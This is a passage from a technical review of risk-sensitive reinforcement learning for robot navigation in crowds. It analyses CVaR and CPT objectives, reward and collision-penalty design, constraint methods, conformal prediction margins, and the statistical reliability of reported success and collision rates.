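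Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They trained eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to score similarly, which made the results look more certain than they were.

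By comparison, the CPT agent's average return was 3% higher than the AVG agent's, and its success rate was 17% higher. The intervals from *CRAX* may overstate the uncertainty here, because *CRAX* trained whole networks, while the CrowdSim agents shared all but their last layer. Sharing the other layers removes one source of variation between the agents, but it also makes all the results depend on a single set of learned features, and a different first stage might have favored a different objective.

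The closest thing to a repetition is the Safety Gym study, in which Markowitz and colleagues trained five agents per objective. Besides having similar average returns, the CPT and expected-reward agents were similar when scored on CPT value:

| Trained on | Point, goals | Car, buttons | Point, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 1.5 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| CPT | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 1.0 | 0.9 ± 1.2 |

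In every environment, the two objectives differ by less than the variation across the five seeds, shown after ±. The later study used different robots, a fixed reference point and a different training method, so it doesn't refute the CrowdSim result. But its results show no sign that CPT training has a general advantage, even on the CPT measure.

Markowitz and colleagues listed more robust learning as a topic for further research. Researchers could repeat the CrowdSim experiment by training all three agents several times from different first-stage networks and scoring every agent on all three objectives. Using the same seeds for each objective and comparing the agents seed by seed could reduce the number of runs needed.

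### Failure in two thirds of crossings

Even the CPT agent failed to reach the goal in 65.7% of episodes. The paper doesn't separate these failures into collisions and time-outs, an important distinction in an experiment about safety. More recent work often does. For example, *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reports success, collision and time-out rates for a robot among 20 pedestrians, with 250 test episodes for each of five seeds.

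The pedestrians' failure to notice the robot doesn't by itself explain the low success rate. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a robot trained among pedestrians who ignored it reached its goal in 96.9% of tests and collided in 2.9%. A robot trained among pedestrians who avoided it, then tested among pedestrians who didn't, collided about half the time. The researchers argue that training among pedestrians who ignore the robot is safer, since real pedestrians may be looking at their phones.

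Learning from images may be part of the reason. Tomilin and colleagues compared agents given images with agents given direct measurements of their surroundings. On three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward from images, and less still when the camera was outside the robot. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. The CrowdSim robot also learned from images, but its images were larger and its task was different.

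The low success rate limits how far the results apply to practical robots. A robot that fails two times out of three can improve by learning to avoid fairly ordinary collisions. The choice of objective could have quite different effects on a robot that already succeeds 97% of the time. For example, CPT's probability weighting changes the weight of a 3% risk proportionally much more than the weight of a 66% risk.

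### Results in denser crowds

| 11 to 15 pedestrians | CVaR | AVG | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.239 | 0.358 | 0.375 |
| Median return | 0.232 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| 1% quantile of return | −0.020 | −0.066 | −0.123 |
| Reached the goal | 1.8% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| Average progress, out of 10 | 3.81 | 5.39 | 5.86 |
| Average duration | 7.14 | 9.07 | 10.55 |
| Average speed towards the goal | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.605 |

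Markowitz and colleagues write that the differences between the CPT and AVG agents persisted in the denser crowds, and on most measures they did. The CPT agent still had the higher average return, by about four standard errors, and its lead in success rate grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.2 percentage points. It was again about 5% slower.

The 1% quantile is an exception: it was better for the CPT agent with 10 pedestrians but worse with 11 to 15 (−0.123 compared with −0.066). The claim that CPT reduces poor outcomes therefore doesn't hold at this quantile in the denser crowds, although the CPT agent may still have had fewer moderately bad episodes.

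Neither result at the 1% quantile is very reliable. The quantile is the return of roughly the 50th-worst of 5,000 episodes, and because of sampling error, its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between the 36th-worst and 64th-worst returns. The paper gives no error bars for it, so it's hard to tell whether the reversal would appear again in another 5,000 crossings.

Oddly, the AVG agent's success rate fell from 29.4% to 18.8% in the denser crowds, but its worst returns improved, with the 1% quantile rising from −0.172 to −0.066. The episodes with the lowest returns in this task are therefore not simply the ones in which the robot hits someone.

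## How the reward function decides which episodes count as bad

CVaR and CPT use only the return of each episode, so an episode counts as bad when its return is low, whatever happened in it. In the 2021 crowd experiment, the return depends on two quantities, the robot's progress $p$ towards the goal and the duration $t$ of the episode:

$$R = 0.1\,p - 0.02\,t$$

Markowitz and colleagues included no bonus for reaching the goal and, as mentioned earlier, no collision penalty.

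The published averages of progress and duration are enough to rebuild the average returns with 10 pedestrians:

| Agent | Reward for progress | Charge for time | Sum | Published average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.435 | −0.172 | 0.263 | 0.262 |
| AVG | 0.623 | −0.205 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| CPT | 0.663 | −0.230 | 0.433 | 0.432 |

The paper says the time penalty applies per step, but the numbers fit only if the penalty is 0.02 per unit of time. The other calculations below for this experiment are also based on interpretations of the paper's formulas and are not results that Markowitz and colleagues report.

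### The lowest returns in CrowdSim

A robot that hits someone at the very start has a return of 0, which is higher than the 1% quantile of all three agents in both the normal and the denser crowds. A return is negative only if the robot moves toward its goal at less than 0.2 units of distance per unit of time, a fifth of its top speed. In the worst 1% of episodes, therefore, the robot waited, wandered or moved away from its goal. The AVG agent's 1% quantile of −0.172, for example, is the return of a robot that makes no progress for 8.6 units of time. Some of these episodes may still have ended in a collision, but they don't include any in which the robot drove straight at its goal and hit the first person in its way.

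This may be why the AVG agent's worst returns improved in denser crowds. Its average episode got shorter, so collisions may have ended some fruitless episodes before the time penalty grew large. This can't be the whole explanation, because the CPT agent's episodes also got shorter, but its 1% quantile got worse.

### When a cautious objective favors a crash

In an invented example, the robot is 7 units from its goal and a dense group of people blocks its way. If it drives on, it gets 2 units closer in 2 units of time and then certainly hits someone. If it waits for 5 units of time, it has an 80% chance of reaching the goal at full speed afterward and a 20% chance that someone walks into it at the end of the wait. The scores below include only the reward still to come.

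| Choice | Possible returns | Average | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wait | 0.46 (80%) or −0.10 (20%) | 0.348 | 0.012 |

The expected-reward agent waits, while the CVaR agent drives into the crowd. Crashing is the low-risk choice under this reward function because it guarantees a small positive return. A collision penalty above 0.74 would make the CVaR agent wait. But if waiting led to a crash at least 25% of the time, no penalty would be large enough, because the worst quarter of episodes would all be crashes whichever option the agent chose.

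The CVaR agent's success rate of 2.8% could therefore be partly due to the reward. Most of its failures were probably collisions, since its episodes lasted 8.6 units of time on average, less than the 10 needed to cross in a straight line at top speed. If the time limit was 25, for example, at most about a third of its episodes could have timed out.

The other possible explanation is failed training. The three agents' unreported CVaR values would help decide between the two explanations, as would the progress, duration and ending of each episode in the worst quarter.

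### A reference point that changes the reward

The CPT agent's reference point also affects which episodes count as bad. It equals 0.5 minus 0.3 times the fraction of the route covered. The 0.3 corresponds to 15 units of time at 0.02 each, so the robot is allowed 15 units for a full crossing and 7.5 for half of one.

If the robot drives at full speed for 3 units and then hits someone, its return is 0.24. With a fixed reference point of 0.2, which applies to a completed crossing, this crash would count as a gain of 0.04. The moving reference point is 0.41 here, so the crash counts as a loss of 0.17.

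As shown earlier, the return minus this reference point is $0.13p - 0.02t - 0.5$, so the CPT agent gains from waiting up to 6.5 units of time for one more unit of progress, compared with 5 for the other agents. This can change the order of two episodes before the utility curve or the probability weighting has any effect:

| Progress | Time | Original return | Return minus reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
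| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The CPT agent leads the AVG agent by 0.014 in average return, but by about 0.027 when progress earns 0.13 per unit. A control is missing: an expected-reward agent that also earns 0.13 per unit of progress would show how much of this lead comes from the higher rate alone.

### Adding a collision penalty

The original CrowdSim reward, from Chen and colleagues, gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. It also gives a small penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of a pedestrian, which Chen and colleagues removed when the pedestrians couldn't see the robot. Time matters only through discounting, at a factor of 0.9 per second for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second. Markowitz and colleagues replaced this reward so that their agents could learn without demonstrations and face an explicit trade-off between speed and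 safety.

A 2025 successor, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, gives +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and 2 points per metre of progress. The table applies these rewards to six hypothetical episodes on a 10-metre route with a 25-second time limit. In every episode that ends in a collision, the robot drives straight at 1 metre per second. The 2025 values are undiscounted.

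| Episode | 2021 reward | 2021 reward, −0.25 per collision | 2021 reward, −1 per collision | 2019 reward | 2025 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at the start | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | −20 |
| Crash halfway | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.15 | −10 |
| Crash 1 metre before the goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −2 |
| Standing still until time runs out | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing in 20 seconds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 30 |
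| Crossing in 10 seconds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 30 |

Under the 2021 reward, standing still scores lowest, and a crash just before the goal scores higher than a slow, safe crossing. Under the 2019 and 2025 rewards, every crash scores lower than standing still. The collision penalty in the 2021 reward would have to be about 0.3 to rank every crash below every completed crossing, and about 1.3 to rank every crash below standing still.

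The same CVaR objective can therefore lead to opposite behaviour under different rewards. A CVaR agent with α = 0.25 might have to choose between standing still and crossing in 10 seconds at some risk of crashing halfway. Under the 2019 reward, it would cross only if that risk was below about 18%, so with crash risks as high as those in the 2021 experiment, it might well learn to stand still. Under the 2021 reward, it would cross even if it was certain to crash halfway.

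### How much risk a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a similar comparison as a check on reward functions. They compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published driving rewards, seven gave the crash a higher score. For the others, the crash risk $q$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good is the solution of

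$$(1-q)\,G_{\text{success}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

where $G$ is the return of each outcome. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favor driving over staying parked with about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

The 2021 CrowdSim reward fails the first check. The 2019 reward passes it, but an agent maximizing that reward would accept a crash risk of up to 70%. The limit rises to 80% without discounting, which Knox and colleagues leave out of their calculations. The 2025 reward has a larger collision penalty but also a larger reward for success, so the agent would accept a risk of up to 75%. For the agent to reject any risk above 1%, the collision penalty would have to be 2,980 instead of 20.

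Robots trained on these rewards can still be much safer than this, because they can usually drive around people instead of choosing between crashing and standing still. The 2025 robot collided in 2.9% of its tests. The accepted risk matters most in dense crowds, where every route is dangerous.

The 2019 values are still in use. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, call safety the most important objective and give it the largest weight in their evaluation, 0.40 out of 1. But in training, their reward for reaching the goal is four times as large as their penalty for a collision.

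### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn that large collision penalties can make a robot freeze in dense crowds. Knox and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where a driving agent at first crashes so often that, with a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn not to drive at all and so never improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better.

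A larger collision penalty also doesn't necessarily make a robot stay further from obstacles. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) found that robots trained with a collision penalty of 5 in an obstacle-avoidance task passed obstacles with an average gap of 9.9 millimetres, no better than with the default penalty. The study tested only two alternative penalties, so a much larger one might still work. But a penalty that applies only on contact does little to favour a wide gap over a narrow one if the robot can steer accurately.

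Zhang and colleagues instead score each situation with a potential, which falls as the robot gets closer to people and rises as it nears the goal. The robot gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls, so it gets feedback well before a collision. In dense crowds, they scale down the penalty for closeness, which could otherwise outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

### What happens when the episode ends

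A collision in CrowdSim also stops the time penalty from accumulating. When the robot is 1 unit from its goal, it can earn at most 0.1 for progress, which offsets the penalty for 5 units of time. If getting past a group would take longer than that, the robot would score higher by driving into someone immediately.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in a task where the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The best policy is to continue if every step gives +1 and to stop immediately if every step gives −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same bias in trained agents. In tasks with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards at each step had shorter episodes but succeeded less often.

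The penalty for running out of time also matters. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, gave their robot 50 points for reaching its goal and took away 50 for a collision or a time-out. In tests with ten pedestrians, the robot timed out in 0.4% of episodes but collided with a pedestrian in 17.4%. Malmir and colleagues think the equal penalties and a reward for moving forward made waiting unattractive.

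Malmir and colleagues' simulated pedestrians probably also contributed to the collisions, since they often walked into the robot. The robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38% of the pedestrian collisions. When the researchers added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision seemed possible within 2 seconds, the collision rate rose to 30.9%. A higher collision penalty might therefore have done little to reduce collisions.

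### Limits instead of penalties

A designer can also keep safety out of the reward and set a limit on it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that some trade-offs are out of reach for any fixed penalty. Suppose a robot can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Average return before penalties | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 20% |
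| Moderate | 0.66 | 10% |
| Careful | 0.60 | 0% |

The fast policy scores highest when the collision penalty is below 1, and the careful policy scores highest when it is above 1. The moderate policy never scores highest, although it is the best of the three for a designer who accepts a crash rate of at most 10%.

A reinforcement-learning agent could do even better by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the fast and careful policies. It would crash in 10% of episodes and have an average return of 0.70. But this mixture is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 1. At that penalty, always driving fast and always driving carefully score just as well, so only a limit on the crash rate would make the agent settle on 10%.

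Some methods penalise the agent for exceeding a limit. *CSPO* (2026) warns that these penalties often have to be large and problem-specific, which can make training noisy and the agent too conservative. The 2025 CrowdSim successor instead adjusts the penalty during training until the average cost matches the limit, much like the constrained method in Safety Gym.

Its limit applies to intrusions, which occur when the robot enters a zone around a pedestrian's current or predicted position. The researchers chose intrusions because collisions are too rare to give the agent regular feedback. They trained one robot for each limit and tested it in 1,250 crossings:

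| Limit on intrusion cost | Collisions | Time per successful crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 5.7% | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 6.2% | 13.0 s |

Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 2.6 seconds to a crossing and prevents about one collision per 40 attempts. Lowering it again to 0.4 adds another 2.4 seconds, and the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. Because there was only one training run per limit, the exact point where lowering it further starts to bring less benefit is uncertain.

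The researchers kept the collision penalty of 20 alongside the limit. Without it, a collision could help the robot stay within the limit by ending the episode before more intrusions add up.

CVaR at α = 0.25 makes each crash count four times as much as it does in expected return, as long as crashes have the lowest returns and occur in fewer than a quarter of episodes. But it does the same for any other episode in the worst quarter, including one in which the robot waited for a gap. By contrast, a limit on intrusions applies only to intrusions, regardless of how the reward ranks slow crossings. However, like the cost limit in Safety Gym, it restricts only the average across episodes.

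Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, leave collisions out of the agent's reward. The agent earns reward for reaching the goal, making progress and moving with a suitable group of pedestrians. It only picks a point to follow, while a separate controller plans the next few movements and keeps the robot away from people. If the agent were trained on CVaR with this reward, its worst episodes would be those with little progress or poor crowd-following, and a collision would lower the return only by preventing the robot from earning reward.

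## Later risk-aware crowd navigation and how its outcomes are measured

Since 2021, crowd-navigation researchers have applied caution to the return, the forecast of where people will walk, or the clearance (the gap between the robot and the nearest person).

### An adjustable level of caution

NAVER LABS, a South Korean technology company, applied CVaR to the return in 2021. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* describes its agent, which uses distributional learning and receives the risk level α as an input alongside its sensor readings. The agent learns policies for many values of α at once, so a user can change α without retraining. NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) gives the example of a very cautious setting near small children and a fast one in warehouse areas that only robots use.

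The task was to follow waypoints through cluttered indoor spaces, which is easier in some ways than crossing a dense crowd. The reward included 10 points for reaching the goal, a 10-point penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in 500 random layouts and tested it on 50 new ones. At α = 0.25, the adjustable agent had fewer collisions and a lower average return than at higher values of α, as intended.

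An agent trained only at α = 0.25 had a much lower return than the others, and on a real robot it wavered from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle. The agent with an adjustable α did better when set to the same value, so the wavering probably came more from how the first agent was trained than from CVaR itself. On a 107.4-metre course through a real office, an agent trained on average reward collided five times, while each of the others collided at most once.

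In simulation, every agent averaged more than 0.15 collisions per episode, which NAVER LABS attributes partly to sparse, cheap sensors. The tests compared collisions and average returns but not CVaR, the measure the agent used, so they don't show whether a lower α improved the worst episodes by that measure.

### Handing over control in unfamiliar situations

In the early 2020s, Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot on a fixed set of recorded crossings. Such a robot can make serious mistakes in situations that the recordings don't cover. The researchers treated leaving the training data as the risk and measured it with

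$$G(s,a) = \max\left\{ -\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a') \right\}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is how common a situation and action are in the recordings, so $-\log P$ is high for unusual ones. $G$ measures the most unusual moment the robot will have to pass through, even if it chooses its later actions to stay as close to the data as possible. When $G$ exceeds a threshold, a simple controller takes over and steers the robot away from people, with only a weak pull towards the goal.

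| Controller, four pedestrians | Collisions | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 18% | 13.4 s |
| Learned policy with risk detector | 5% | 15.0 s |
| Simple controller alone | 0% | 18.4 s |

The detector prevented most of the collisions but added 1.6 seconds to crossings. With a different network design, the learned policy collided in 67% of crossings. A strict threshold cut this to 1%, but crossings then took 18.9 seconds, so the simple controller alone would have been faster and safer. This fallback is worthwhile only if the learned policy is good enough to save time when it is in control.

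### Margins around forecast positions

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a forecast and sets its size from the errors of earlier forecasts. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, the 2025 study discussed earlier, uses an adaptive version. Once a pedestrian's true position is known, the system updates the margin $q$:

$$q \leftarrow q + g\,(m - 0.1)$$

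where $m$ is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a step size. With $g = 0.1$ metres, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each correct forecast narrows it by 1 centimetre. These changes balance when 10% of forecasts miss, so the margin settles near the 90% quantile of the forecast error. The method needs no model of how those errors arise. In tests, the margins contained the true position 90 to 92% of the time for forecasts up to five steps ahead.

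Here the forecast is cautious, while the policy still maximises average return under a limit on average intrusion into the margins. The study also tested the parts separately, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | Collisions | Time per successful crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No margins and no limit | 7.3% | 12.9 s |
| Margins as an input, no limit | 5.9% | 13.4 s |
| Margins and limit | 2.9% | 17.5 s |

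The limit accounts for most of the reduction in collisions and nearly all of the extra time. Uncertainty estimates for the forecasts help the robot a little, but without the limit it has no added incentive to keep its distance.

When a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 metres per second, the full system's collision rate rose to 12.8%, while the version with neither part reached 25.8%. The margins widen when forecasts get worse, which gives the robot some protection in a crowd it hasn't trained for.

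### Ellipses and the worst 5% of episodes

If a forecast is usually wrong in one direction, a circular margin has to grow in every direction to cover the error. In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses:

$$(x - \hat p)^\top S^{-1} (x - \hat p) \le \tau^2, \qquad \det S = 1$$

Here $\hat p$ is the forecast position. The matrix $S$, which the system estimates from past errors, sets the ellipse's direction and proportions, and $\tau$ sets its size. The system applies the same kind of update to $\tau$ as to the circular margin. In two unfamiliar types of crowd, the ellipses averaged 0.35 square metres, compared with 0.89 for circles, but contained the pedestrian's true position more often (79 to 88% of the time, compared with 73 to 85%). Both fell short of the 90% target, partly because the system caps the size of the margins.

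The second change is to the safety limit, which Li and colleagues apply to the average cost of the worst 5% of recent episodes instead of all episodes. When this average, the CVaR, exceeds the limit, a controller raises the penalty on safety costs. The policy still learns from all episodes, which avoids the standard CVaR gradient's blindness to success. However, the higher penalty applies to every episode and doesn't direct learning towards the worst ones.

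In the familiar crowd, with 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square, the new system and the 2025 one performed similarly:

| Measure | New system | 2025 system |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 97.76% | 97.28% |
| Collisions | 2.24% | 2.72% |
| Time per successful crossing | 16.98 s | 17.51 s |
| Path length | 16.66 m | 17.11 m |
| Time steps with intrusion | 4.29% | 3.07% |

Each system made 1,250 test crossings, so the collision rates correspond to 28 and 34 collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in intrusion is much better supported, at about ten standard errors, judging by the variation across the five sets of 250 crossings. The clearest change in the familiar crowd is that the new robot spends more time in people's way.

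The collision rates differed more in unfamiliar crowds. Li and colleagues also tested their new training method with circular margins, which helps separate the two changes:

| Change in the crowd | 2025 system | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams of people cross the route | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Streams of people merge on the route | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
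| Most people speed up during the episode | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The total reduction is more than three standard errors in each row. The ellipses helped most when people crossed the route, while the new training helped more in the other two crowds. That training also changes the cost function and the rule for adjusting the penalty, so the results don't isolate the effect of CVaR.

### Checking the clearance of each path

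Some recent systems plan several possible movements and check them before the robot acts. In *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a planner first proposes a short path, treating conformal margins as a preference. A separate check then accepts the path only if its clearance from every forecast position is at least the required gap plus the margin. If the path fails, the system tries holding, slowing and turning, and brakes if none of these passes.

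An older planner that treated the margins as strict constraints often had no path that satisfied them. With eight people walking towards the robot, it averaged 102 seconds and never reached the goal in time. CoCoNav averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in nine of ten trials.

Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone in the long run. The limit is the chosen error rate, plus the share of moments when the system misses a pedestrian or finds no path that passes the check, plus a term that shrinks to zero. The guarantee is weakest in very dense crowds, where it would be most useful, because those failures are more common there.

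Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Risk It!*, apply risk to the clearance directly. Their planner, DRIP, uses readings from a laser scanner to predict a distribution for the smallest clearance along each candidate path. It then measures how far this clearance falls short of a safety buffer. If a fraction $q$ of the predictions fall short by an amount $h$ and the rest don't fall short at all, the risk score simplifies to

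$$2q^2\left(1 - e^{-h/\ell}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a scale that the network chooses for each path. For the same $h$ and $\ell$, a 5% chance of a shortfall counts only a hundredth as much as a 50% chance, whereas in an ordinary average it would count a tenth as much. DRIP's score thus plays down rare events, the opposite of what CVaR and CPT usually do, although the learned scale may partly compensate.

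In a simulated lobby with 45 pedestrians, DRIP succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and the best competing planner in 82, a difference of 0.6 standard errors. The evidence that DRIP does better is stronger with noise added to the scanner, where it succeeded in 43 of 50 runs and the next best planner in 32. On real robots, DRIP succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

Malmir and colleagues train their robot, TASC, on expected return but give it a cautious estimate of the time until a collision. They divide the gap between the robot and each pedestrian by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the robot and pedestrian keep constant velocities, this never overestimates the time to contact. The estimate is both an input to the policy and part of the reward.

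### Which results are comparable

| System | Where caution applies | Pedestrians | Success | Collisions | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Forecast and worst episode costs | 20 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 1,250 |
| 2025 conformal system | Forecast | 20 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 1,250 |
| TASC | Time-to-collision estimate | 10 | 78.8% | 17.4%, plus 3.6% with walls | 10,000 |
| CoCoNav | Forecast and clearance | 12 | 80–100% | 0–10% | 10 per type of crowd |
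| DRIP | Clearance | 45 | 85% | Not separated from time-outs | 100 |

Only the first two systems faced the same simulated crowd. TASC's robot can't move sideways or reverse, and its room has walls. Its pedestrians react to the robot only when it is nearby and in front of them. DRIP's lobby contains more people, but that number alone is a poor measure of how crowded the robot's route is. The table therefore doesn't show that TASC is the least safe design or that DRIP handles crowds better than CoCoNav.

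CoCoNav's small number of trials also makes its collision rates very uncertain. If a robot has no collisions in ten trials, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, since a robot with that rate would complete ten trials without a collision about 5% of the time.

### What the usual measures leave out

Success, collision and time-out rates can be misleading if studies define them differently. Guo and colleagues count any approach closer than a set distance as a collision, and the episode can continue afterwards. This is why CoCoNav has a 100% success rate and a 10% collision rate in one type of crowd.

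Malmir and colleagues simulate 10,000 rooms in parallel for slightly longer than the time limit and count only the first episode in each room. Counting second episodes too would give short episodes too much weight, because a second episode would finish within the test only if it was short.

Most of these studies average travel time over successful crossings only, which makes a robot that fails the hard crossings look faster. Suppose 60 of 100 crossings are easy and 40 are hard. A careful robot completes the easy ones in 12 seconds and the hard ones in 24. A reckless robot completes the easy ones in 13 seconds and crashes after 5 seconds in every hard one. The careful robot's average is 16.8 seconds and the reckless robot's is 13, even though the careful robot is faster on the easy crossings.

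| Method of averaging | Careful robot | Reckless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossings only | 16.8 s | 13.0 s |
| All crossings, up to the end or crash | 16.8 s | 9.8 s |
| Only crossings both robots complete | 12.0 s | 13.0 s |
| All crossings, with failures counted as 50 s | 16.8 s | 27.8 s |

The reckless robot is slower on every crossing it completes but looks faster by the first two methods.

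Something similar may have happened in Li and colleagues' tests of CrowdNav++, an earlier learned system. In the familiar crowd, it succeeded in 87.6% of crossings and took 14.0 seconds. When streams of people crossed its route, its success rate fell to 60.6% and its travel time to 13.0 seconds. In the same crowd, the ellipse-based system succeeded in 77.7% of crossings and took 17.4 seconds. If each failure counted as 50 seconds, the time limit, CrowdNav++ would be the slower system, averaging 27.6 seconds against 24.7. This penalty is arbitrary, since a collision is not just a delay, but it shows how much the comparison depends on leaving out failed crossings.

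The 2025 study averages path length over all episodes, including those cut short by a crash, while Zhu and colleagues exclude episodes with collisions. The 2025 system's average path is 24.3 metres in its own study but 17.1 metres in Li and colleagues' tests, with almost the same travel time. The longer path would require an average speed of about 1.4 metres per second, above the robot's stated maximum of 1. The speed limit may apply to each axis separately, or the two studies may calculate length differently.

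The intrusion ratio is the share of time steps in which the robot enters places that people are about to occupy. It reflects discomfort that collision rates don't measure. Social distance is the robot's average distance to the nearest person during those time steps only. A robot that intrudes often but slightly can therefore score better on social distance than one that intrudes rarely but comes closer. Zhu and colleagues also report how often the robot's speed drops to zero, which helps detect freezing but also counts sensible pauses.

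### Sampling error in rare failures

For two collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The rates of 2.24% and 2.72% would differ by about 2.2 standard errors with 10,000 episodes per robot, but by only 0.7 with 1,000. Researchers commonly require a difference of about two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 16,500 episodes per robot, though testing both robots with the same crowds could reduce that number.

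Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many episodes because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. With 28 collisions, the standard error of the collision rate is about 19% of the rate itself. If a robot collided a tenth as often, measuring its collision rate with the same relative precision would take about ten times as many episodes.

Quantiles in the tail have the same problem, including the 1% quantiles in the 2021 crowd experiment, which rest on about 50 episodes each. The standard error of a quantile at level $u$ is approximately

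$$\frac{1}{f(F^{-1}(u))}\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}$$

where $f$ is the density of returns, which is low in the tails. If returns followed a bell curve, the 1% quantile would need about 14 times as many episodes as the average return for the same standard error.

### Stochastic dominance

A single score depends on how the designer weighs good and bad episodes, but one policy can be better than another under many weightings. A policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its return is at least as high at every rank and higher at some. Its average return, CVaR at every α and CPT value with any reference point are then also at least as high. Neither route dominates in the two-route example, because the detour is better in some of the worst episodes and the direct route is better in most of the others.

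Second-order dominance is a weaker condition, requiring only that the policy's CVaR is at least as high at every α and higher at some. Suppose the designer speeds up the detour so that a safe crossing returns 0.75 instead of 0.65. Fast crossings on the direct route still return 0.8, so the detour lacks first-order dominance. But its average return is now 0.7435, compared with 0.73 for the direct route, and its CVaR is at least as high at every α. Every objective that maximises an increasing concave utility, or that never gives better ranks more weight than worse ones, now scores the detour at least as high as the direct route. An optimistic objective can still score the direct route higher. With $\eta_W = -0.5$, the Wang weighting gives the direct route 0.774 and the detour 0.748.

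Crowd-navigation studies could use the same idea without choosing a collision penalty. Most designers would presumably rank the outcomes, from worst to best, as a collision, a time-out, a slow crossing and a fast crossing. One robot then dominates another if it has no more collisions, no more failures in total and at least as many successful crossings within every time limit. The ellipse-based system probably doesn't dominate CrowdNav++ in the crossing streams, because CrowdNav++ is likely to have more successful crossings within about 13 seconds. Published averages can't show whether this is true. A graph of the share of successful crossings against time would, but curves that are close together in the tail could cross by chance.

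### Differences between training runs

With $m$ training runs and $n$ independent test episodes per run, the squared standard error of a collision rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of the true collision rate across training runs. As $n$ grows, the second term disappears but the first remains.

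The first term can be very large. When the 2025 study tested CrowdNav++ among pedestrians who walked in groups, its collision rate averaged 18.1% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.2 percentage points. Sampling error in 1,250 test crossings would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. In the kind of crowd CrowdNav++ was trained for, the standard deviation was 0.6 points. Networks with nearly the same collision rate in the crowd they were trained for can therefore have very different rates in another.

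The standard deviation for the 2025 system in the familiar crowd was also 0.6 points. Sampling error probably explains much of this, leaving about 0.4 points for differences between training runs. This is a rough estimate from three runs, but if it is right, two systems with the same average performance, each trained once, would typically differ by about half a point, which is as large as the difference between 2.24% and 2.72%. Li and colleagues describe five evaluation seeds but no repeated training runs, so even a very large test of their network wouldn't show that their method has fewer collisions in the familiar crowd.

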